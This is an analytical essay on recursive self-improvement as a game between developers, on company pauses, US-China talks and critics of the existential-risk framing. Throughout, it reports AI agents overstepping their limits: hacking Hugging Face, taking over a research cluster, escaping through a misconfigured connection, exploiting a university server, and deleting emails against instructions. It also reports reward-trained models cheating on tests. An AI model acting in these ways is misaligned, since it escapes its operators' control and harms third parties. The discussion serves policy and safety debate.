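At the FAR.AI event in October, some people described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started it, but each company or country would do better by starting. Others disagreed. Conitzer tested the idea with a game between two players, A and B, each of which either starts recursive self-improvement or abstains.

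A player that starts a process gains 1, and each process does expected damage r to each player. If the damages are additive, two processes do expected damage 2r to each player. Each cell in the tables lists A's result first.

| Damages add up | B starts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A abstains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting gives A a benefit of 1 and additional damage of r. It therefore pays to start whenever r is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is worse than nothing when r is above 1/2. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r lies between those values, as it does at 3/4:

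| Damages add up, r = 3/4 | B starts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A abstains** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Both players start and lose 1/2, though both could have had 0. If r is only 1/4, both still start, but each gains 1/2 and has nothing to regret. At r = 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does:

| Damages add up, r = 3/2 | B starts | B abstains |
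|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A abstains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

In that case the players do not need a treaty. They only need to recognise how large the damage is.

The damages might not add up, however. Perhaps every such process would end humanity or none would, so that a second one makes no difference. With r = 3/2, the game then becomes:

| Damages do not add up, r = 3/2 | B starts | B abstains |
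|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A abstains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

A should abstain if B does, but if B starts, A will suffer the damage anyway and might as well take the benefit. This gives two equilibria, both abstaining or both starting, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Both players prefer to abstain together, but each has to trust the other enough to do so. Starting gives A −1/2, and abstaining gives it −3/2 times the chance that B starts, so A should abstain only if that chance is below one in three. The players need less trust when they expect more damage. If r were 10, A should abstain unless the chance of B starting was above 90%.

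Conitzer compares this game to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If the materials are as bad as they fear, one candle will burn down the house, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles may as well light some too. Conitzer finds this crazy and suggests that people could end up doing it only out of habit. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles without starting a fire, and when the shop suddenly has only large ones, each still expects the other to keep lighting them. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

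He thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and would have two equilibria for r between 1 and 2. For r above 2, abstaining would always be best.

### Which game are the developers playing?

Much of the disagreement about slowing down is over the size of r and whether the damages add up. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". If he is right about the stakes, r may be high enough that a company should stop even if its rival continues. Conitzer thinks most people at the FAR.AI event would put r far above 3/2. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes damages that do not add up, because one builder is enough to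 kill everyone.

The game with two equilibria also applies to the argument that someone else, probably China, will build the technology anyway. A columnist in Mint rejects this rhetoric of inevitability. The game partly supports the columnist, because a rival's decision to start may depend on what it expects us to do. But in that game, a player with good evidence that its rival has already started gains nothing by abstaining.

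Someone has to change the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because better information about the risk is not enough to make the players abstain. At r = 3/4, a player gains only 1/4 by starting, so a reliable penalty larger than that would make abstaining the better choice for both. The dilemma may help explain why companies have not given up the dangerous kind of agent that Newport thinks they could do without. Each company might accept a rule that bound everyone but still be unwilling to give up these agents first.

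The game leaves out everyone who does not own an AI company. A company that starts gets the whole benefit, but the damage is spread across everyone, so at r = 1/4 each company gains 1/2 while a bystander loses 1/2. The public could therefore be right to object even if both companies are right that starting is good for them.

### The case for going ahead

Jeff Clune would dispute the assumption that bystanders gain nothing. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company devoted to self-improving AI, and co-wrote a paper in *Science* calling on humanity to prioritize AI safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the question and gives three reasons for going ahead.

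He first argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligent AI could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damaging ecosystems, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. If one player's starting also gave its rival a gain of 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma at r = 3/4 would disappear, because two players that both started would each end up with 1/2.

Delaying the research could do serious harm. About 60 million people die each year. If self-improving AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on what developers would do during the year to reduce that risk.

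Clune's second reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. That makes sense if a careful developer replaces a careless one. If the careful developer only joins the race, the careless one's process is still running, and the expected harm is greater where damages from separate processes add up. A new company also gives its rivals another reason to think that abstaining is pointless.

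His third reason is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built tools that automatically search models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can correct. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment research suggest that such methods can help, at least with failures people know how to measure. However, developers can use these tools on today's models without starting full recursive self-improvement.

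Conitzer does not put a value on r. He says people do not yet understand the risks well enough to think coherently about them, and cannot claim that recursive self-improvement is safe until they do. His working group at the event tried to list conditions for proceeding and produced a long spreadsheet. The conditions included reducing security flaws, understanding how to align far more advanced systems, and ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. One person assigned to the group declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list.

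### What the companies have paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down without waiting for a treaty. The pauses have been short, and other research has continued.

| Developer | What it paused | What continued | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of training on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests | Over |
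| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests using teams of agents | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | Smaller-scale research | In force until at least January |

The summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The September pause lasted 11 days. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

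OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. But the company itself decides when to do so and when its fixes are good enough. A company that pauses alone also takes a commercial risk, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

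On 30 November Amodei published a second part. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before starting. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

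Developers may still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma despite these pauses, because a short pause sacrifices much less than giving up recursive self-improvement. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, the fastest rate in the UN Panel's range, a six-week pause lasts about a third of one doubling period. Amodei also acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time. OpenAI had a reason to stop in July regardless of what its rivals did, because its agents had taken over one of its own research clusters.

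Amodei now wants a law, and argues that voluntary measures cannot ensure that everyone complies. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and government agencies or licensed auditors would test models. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. According to the Ukrainian edition of UA.News, he compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. He also considers fully autonomous self-improvement dangerous and wants to limit its speed. That proposal would do the most to change the payoffs in Conitzer's game.

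Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would require a way to measure the difference, and existing tests are already becoming inadequate as the models improve.

Both companies may have commercial motives. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the essay, and a large company could bear costly rules more easily than a small rival. These motives are a reason to examine the details of any law, but they do not reduce the risk.

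### Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

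The American and Chinese governments disagree on regulation. China stressed keeping advanced systems under human control, according to the news site Arab48, while President Trump opposed new rules before the summit that might slow development. He added that the American authorities could step in when necessary. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said America is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up.

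In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

A warning channel could help contain an accident, such as an AI-driven attack that shut down a hospital. It would do less to solve the problem in Conitzer's game, because a player deciding whether to abstain needs to know whether its rival has started, and a rival making good progress has no incident to report. Inspections of large training runs would be more useful there, but they would expose information each side wants to protect. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that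 to exchange warnings, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

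## What do critics say is wrong with this framing?

Most critics of the existential framing accept that the summer's break-ins happened and that companies should prevent more of them. They object to how people describe the break-ins, to the inference from break-ins to extinction, or to how much attention extinction gets. Some of these objections conflict, and some support part of the worry they are meant to answer.

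### The word "rogue"

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for headlines but obscures important issues. A rogue turns against an authority for reasons of its own. Readers who see the July agents this way may not ask who gave them impossible tasks, switched off their safeguards and left them running for days.

In *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an Indian Express columnist also objects to the terms "agent", "message board" and "messages" because they exaggerate what the technology can do and obscure the actual problem. The Social Europe essay makes a similar point about responsibility. It argues that the July agents broke out to serve a goal that people had assigned, which is "obedience, not rebellion", so the people who set the goal and the operating limits remain accountable.

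Plainer language changes less than these critics suggest. Moody's own article describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They created an account whose username matched the administrator's except for one letter, which was a nearly identical Cyrillic character. A report could leave out motives and say that the model's output included a request to open an account under that name, but the account would look just as convincing to the wiki's users.

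Casey Newton, a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers the point about responsibility in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. OpenAI was at fault for leaving its agents unattended, and the agents also did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted. Similarly, a dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner didn't want it to.

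It can also be useful to talk about an agent's aims. Without mentioning what the July agents were looking for, it is hard to explain why hiding the answer keys would not have stopped them. The mistake is to assume that a system with an aim in this sense must also resent its makers or want to be free.

### Is the danger a sales pitch?

John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, suspects that companies benefit from frightening stories about their products. "All publicity is good publicity," he told Anadolu. The Indian Express columnist calls the choice between immense wealth and existential threat a "cynical misdirection" because both options present the technology as immensely powerful.

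Conitzer thinks scepticism about AI companies' claims is healthy, but he wonders whether any company would really market its product on how much damage it can do. It seems to him that many of the employees who raise the alarm are entirely sincere, though his argument does not depend on that. Newton adds that the July attack does not look like advertising, since OpenAI failed to notice it for several days and the police became involved.

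Critics disagree about the motive for the warnings. Newport thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are acting outside their market interest. He guesses, though he admits he is uncertain, that their leaders believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, the warnings are sincere, and the problem is the leaders' beliefs.

A more careful version of the objection is that warnings about AI can help the companies whatever the motives behind them. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus discusses people who warned that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was about to arrive. They wanted to slow the companies down. Marcus argues that they instead gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

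Conitzer's doubts do not rebut this, because a sincere warning can attract investors as easily as a cynical one. But Marcus does not measure how much investment came from the warnings and how much from what the products could do. Even if the warnings sped up the race, that would be a reason to word them differently, but would have no bearing on whether they are true.

Calls for regulation are similarly hard to interpret. Anadolu reports that 1,378 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in July urging the American government to support an international effort to regulate AI models. Thickstun points out that OpenAI could gain from rules that put the large developers at the centre of oversight, even though asking for regulation seems to go against a developer's interests.

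The suspicion should therefore count most against claims that only the companies can check, such as Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads, and least where someone else found the evidence, as Hugging Face did in July.

### Dangerous without superintelligence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among the most alarmed critics of AI companies, yet he does not expect extinction. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that humans are too spread out, diverse and resilient for machines to wipe out. He thinks people would fight back against a machine takeover and survive, though possibly with casualties. He sums up his position as a low p(doom) and a high "p(dystopia)".

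Marcus does fear catastrophes, including AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He thinks today's systems are too unreliable, not too smart, and for four years has compared them to bulls in a china shop. Newport also expects great harm from AI that is not superintelligent.

These arguments support the first half of the worry about self-directing agents. Marcus and Newport agree that people are giving powerful tools to systems that lack the judgement to use them safely, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether the damage could be permanent.

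Marcus's reason for optimism is a stronger argument against extinction than against a permanent loss of influence, which people could survive. His dystopia would itself be an existential catastrophe if people could never escape it, although he does not claim that it would last.

Calling agents "too unreliable" also leaves out part of the problem. In UnHerd's *Moltbook won’t save you* (2026), Marcus recalls AutoGPT, an early and briefly popular agent program. It got stuck in loops, made things up and cost a lot to run, and people lost patience with it before it could do much harm. But OpenClaw, which a security researcher half-jokingly described to Marcus as AutoGPT with "more access and worse consequences", works well enough for people to hand over their passwords.

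AutoGPT was less reliable than its successors and did less damage, because it was generally incompetent. The July agents were skilled and persistent but unreliable in a narrower sense, because they did not stay within their instructions. If developers keep improving agents' skills faster than their obedience to instructions, the unreliable systems that worry Marcus will become more like the ones that worry Soares.

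Marcus would like developers to return to deterministic AI, which follows instructions consistently. He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But determinism in the strict sense only means that the same input always produces the same output. A language model can be run that way and may still give the same bad answer every time. Marcus needs a system whose behaviour people can predict in situations they have not tested, and a route planner is predictable in that way largely because it can do so little.

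### Marcus's proposed recall

On 10 October, after *The New York Times* reported further incidents at Anthropic, Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, called on the American government to recall these agents, "just like a car with defective brakes", until developers fixed them. Two weeks earlier, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, had drawn attention to an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most were not known to have caused harm outside those companies.

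A recall like those for cars would face two difficulties. Carmakers usually know which part is faulty and how to replace it, but Marcus himself says the AI industry has no real way to make language models reliable, so a temporary recall might last for years. Carmakers can also ask owners to bring their cars in, but OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, and many users would presumably keep it.

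The recall would also cover many agents that seem to do little harm. Newport reports that OpenAI scanned "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. OpenAI was examining its own product, so an outside check would help, but the result is some evidence that ordinary coding agents are much safer than agents in hacking tests.

Two critics want narrower bans. Newport wants companies to give up only the long-running agents with hacking tools. Davenport, who thinks the potential for mischief rises with the number of agents, would outlaw large swarms but allow small groups that people can follow. Either rule would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but neither would have covered the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking while working alone on an errand.

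The OpenAI agent that escaped on 20 September was not taking a hacking test either. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that its task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a post. When its search tool gave no answer and it could not reach other search engines, it found a badly configured connection and used it to question an outside chatbot.

OpenAI has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, so its agents practise on a large store of saved web pages. According to Ynet, Anthropic had already removed live access from all its internal tests, but OpenAI's change does not stop customers' agents from browsing. The companies have thus accepted, for part of their research, the restriction that Marcus wants for agents on the market. They could defend the difference by pointing out that research models often run without the safeguards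 customers get, though Marcus could object that it is customers' agents that hold real passwords.

Limiting what agents may do might achieve more than banning certain kinds of agents. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* proposes that companies give agents more autonomy when mistakes are easier to undo. For example, an agent could move emails to a bin without asking but would need approval to erase them. Marcus's suggestions in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* are compatible with this. He wants binding standards, like those in finance, that would require companies to monitor their agents and use the best available sandboxes. Regulators could tighten these standards over time.

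### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against expecting sudden upheaval in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies must still build useful products with it, and people must reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Rules and caution slow adoption further in places where mistakes can kill, such as hospitals.

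If that is right, people will have time to find faults in AI agents before much depends on them. Recent business figures fit the argument. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that agents ordered 500 meals and four rides, or about one order in 635,000. She also cites a review by the research firm Gartner, in which fewer than 10% of companies' agent projects were producing a robust return. Australia's Commonwealth Bank dropped plans to cut 45 customer-service jobs after its agents increased customer calls.

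But slow adoption gives little protection against agents that only their developer uses. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, and AI companies adopt their own agents much faster than other businesses do. Institutions that are slow to change may delay a gradual loss of control, but they can do less about an abrupt one, which could begin inside a laboratory.

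Low demand may also push companies towards riskier uses. Olson estimates that the use of agents would have to grow by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify the industry's spending on data centres. That pressure gives companies a reason to allow agents more access and more kinds of work. Some products are already spreading quickly. Meta's agent Muse, for example, reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks.

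The summer's incidents do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since normal technologies also have accidents, and people improve the safety rules afterward. An agent that survived on outside computers despite efforts to remove it would be harder to reconcile with their view. It would also count against their view if AI research kept accelerating and its results quickly changed the rest of the economy, though there are technical reasons to doubt that research will keep accelerating.

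### Are probabilities of doom worth anything?

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay published in Breakthrough Journal in November, argues that people should examine the actual paths to a catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about risk. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from what they consider apocalyptic exaggeration.

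The essayists cite a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions might die. It considered extinction through global warming plausible because AI might secretly produce huge amounts of potent greenhouse gases. The essayists ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads.

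This is a good objection to those two conclusions, and a wider warning about studies that analyse each danger separately. It also shows that extinction is a strange standard for safety, since a nuclear war that left survivors would count as safe. The essayists want more attention given to catastrophes short of extinction, particularly those in which governments or criminals misuse AI.

However, regulating a risk still requires a judgement about how likely it is, even if no one states a probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. On cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who accepts or rejects the rule takes a position on whether it does, and stating the number at least lets other people dispute it.

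An estimate can also follow a path step by step. Carlsmith's has six premises, so readers can identify the ones they doubt and see how their doubts change the result. The essayists' complaint applies better to a single figure given without steps, such as Evan Hubinger's, because readers can't tell which path he has in mind or what evidence would change his estimate.

The difference between "catastrophic" and "existential" matters less for some decisions than for others. A company deciding whether to monitor its agents does not need to know whether the worst case is a million deaths or extinction, because either would justify the expense. Marcus said in September that he would support one proposal if its wording changed from "existential" to "catastrophic". But a government might reasonably allow some research and learn from the accidents if people could recover from the worst case, which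 it could not do if nobody would survive.

The essayists also argue that misalignment is an incoherent idea. People call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys instructions by hacking a website to solve a problem. The essayists add that humans have no single will for a model to match, since armies are building autonomous weapons to kill.

The word is ambiguous because it covers different failures, but it is still coherent. A model that helps a terrorist does what its user wants against its developer's wishes. The July agents went against instructions from OpenAI, which was both their developer and their user. OpenAI clearly did not want its agents inside Hugging Face, whether or not anyone can settle what humanity as a whole wants.

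Finally, the essayists find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They say every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, much like flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face but not the September escape, which began with a search task in a training run. Ynet also describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude to do a scientific analysis, a task unrelated to hacking, with a tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, Claude exploited a weakness in the site to run the calculation on the university's server. The actual harm was minimal.

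### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

People who study AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. The Indian Express columnist argues similarly that the real problem is who owns AI, and that the technology speeds up existing social and economic problems by automating past patterns.

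In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its potential benefits. If the claim were true, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have become less concerned about immediate harms.

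The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but left them just as worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi says that public debate should not be "either-or". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", so she was hardly biased in favour of the existential framing.

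The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading headlines, so they are good evidence about readers but much weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and gives four to extinction, only six are left for everything else. But the fear of extinction might persuade the committee to hold twenty. To find out which happens, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and newspaper space before and after extinction risk became prominent.

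Outside audits and mandatory incident reports would serve both causes, since they could reveal a biased hiring system as well as an agent that escapes its sandbox. A limit on the size of training runs would serve only one, since it would do nothing for someone a biased hiring system has already rejected.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism, that campaigns warning of existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the warnings and their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the 2026 incidents, which gave campaigners more concrete examples to use. Their finding is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a message can win little support without reducing concern about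 other things.

### Testing the toddler comparison

The comparison of agents to toddlers with power tools fits best where an agent has more power than judgement. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) describes a case from February. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway. She sent messages from her phone ordering it to stop, which had no effect, and then had to run to the computer hosting it.

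A parent can take a saw from a toddler. Yue could do something similar because the program was on her own machine, and OpenAI could in July because it owned the computers. Nobody could do this to an agent whose copies were running in unknown places. The comparison is therefore reassuring about restraining an agent only if people know where it is and can reach it.

The toddler comparison is also wrong about knowledge. A toddler does not understand how a saw works or why it is dangerous, but the July agents had expert knowledge of hacking, and many recognised that their attack was unethical. According to Social Europe, a minority refused to take part for that reason. The agents that recognised this and took part anyway would need something other than more teaching.

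As toddlers grow up and become more capable, most come to care about other people without anyone designing the process. An AI model does not mature by itself. Its developer usually replaces it with a newer model, which may behave better, as Anthropic cautiously hopes, but only if training makes it do so. A toddler also can't be in 700 places at once or pass a bad habit directly to every other toddler.

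Nate Soares's position implies that the comparison understates the problem. Adults can manage toddlers because adults are stronger and know more, but Soares worries about AI systems that would be stronger and know more than people. In an interview that DT Next published, he called the July attack "GPT's first felony" because a human who did the same would face severe punishment. He thinks nobody has yet figured out how to make AI care about humanity, though he considers this an engineering problem that people could solve with enough time.

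Sceptics think the comparison overstates how much an agent resembles a mind. Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, likens an agent to a macro, a recorded series of steps that an office program can repeat. He imagines a macro that picks a helpful friend from a list and emails them for help writing macros. If the friend is a language model and the macro runs whatever comes back, the result is much like the loop behind an agent. A reader commenting on an essay in Persuasion describes a simpler machine, a calculator wired to a gun that fires whenever the answer is 13. It would shoot someone who entered 6 + 7, even though it has nothing like a mind.

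Each comparison points towards a different remedy:

| Comparison | What it captures | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler with power tools | Powerful tools without judgement | Take the tools away, and supervise |
| Bull in a china shop (Marcus) | Strength that is difficult to control | Keep agents off the internet |
| Genie (Schneier) | A request carried out in an unwanted way | State the limits as well as the wish |
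| Office macro (Davies) | A program that runs steps nobody has checked | Check the steps, and hold the owner responsible |
| Calculator with a gun (a commenter in Persuasion) | Harm without a mind | Disconnect the gun |

The macro and calculator comparisons are useful correctives because they direct attention to the person who connected the parts. But the July attack was hard to foresee because nobody could have listed in advance what the agents would try, and the comparisons leave this out. A calculator that fires at 13 will do so every time, and its owner can list every sum that sets it off.

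Brown, another sceptic, thinks AI threatens civilisation, but not by becoming superhuman. Drawing on a practitioner who writes as Sam, he contrasts language models with earlier game-playing systems. Those systems learned by trial and error which moves led towards a final goal, so one could loosely say that they wanted something. A language model learns mainly to predict the next word. Brown concludes that it has no final goal or representation of the world, and so cannot work out what its actions will change.

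That conclusion is too strong. In a passage Brown quotes, Sam allows that training on such a scale may leave a model with a surprising amount of knowledge about how the world fits together. Brown also describes how developers now run the code a model writes and reward the model when the code passes a test, which is a way of learning from success. OpenAI found that rewards of this kind had made its research model more likely to cheat. Training can make such a model persist towards a result whether or not it wants anything.
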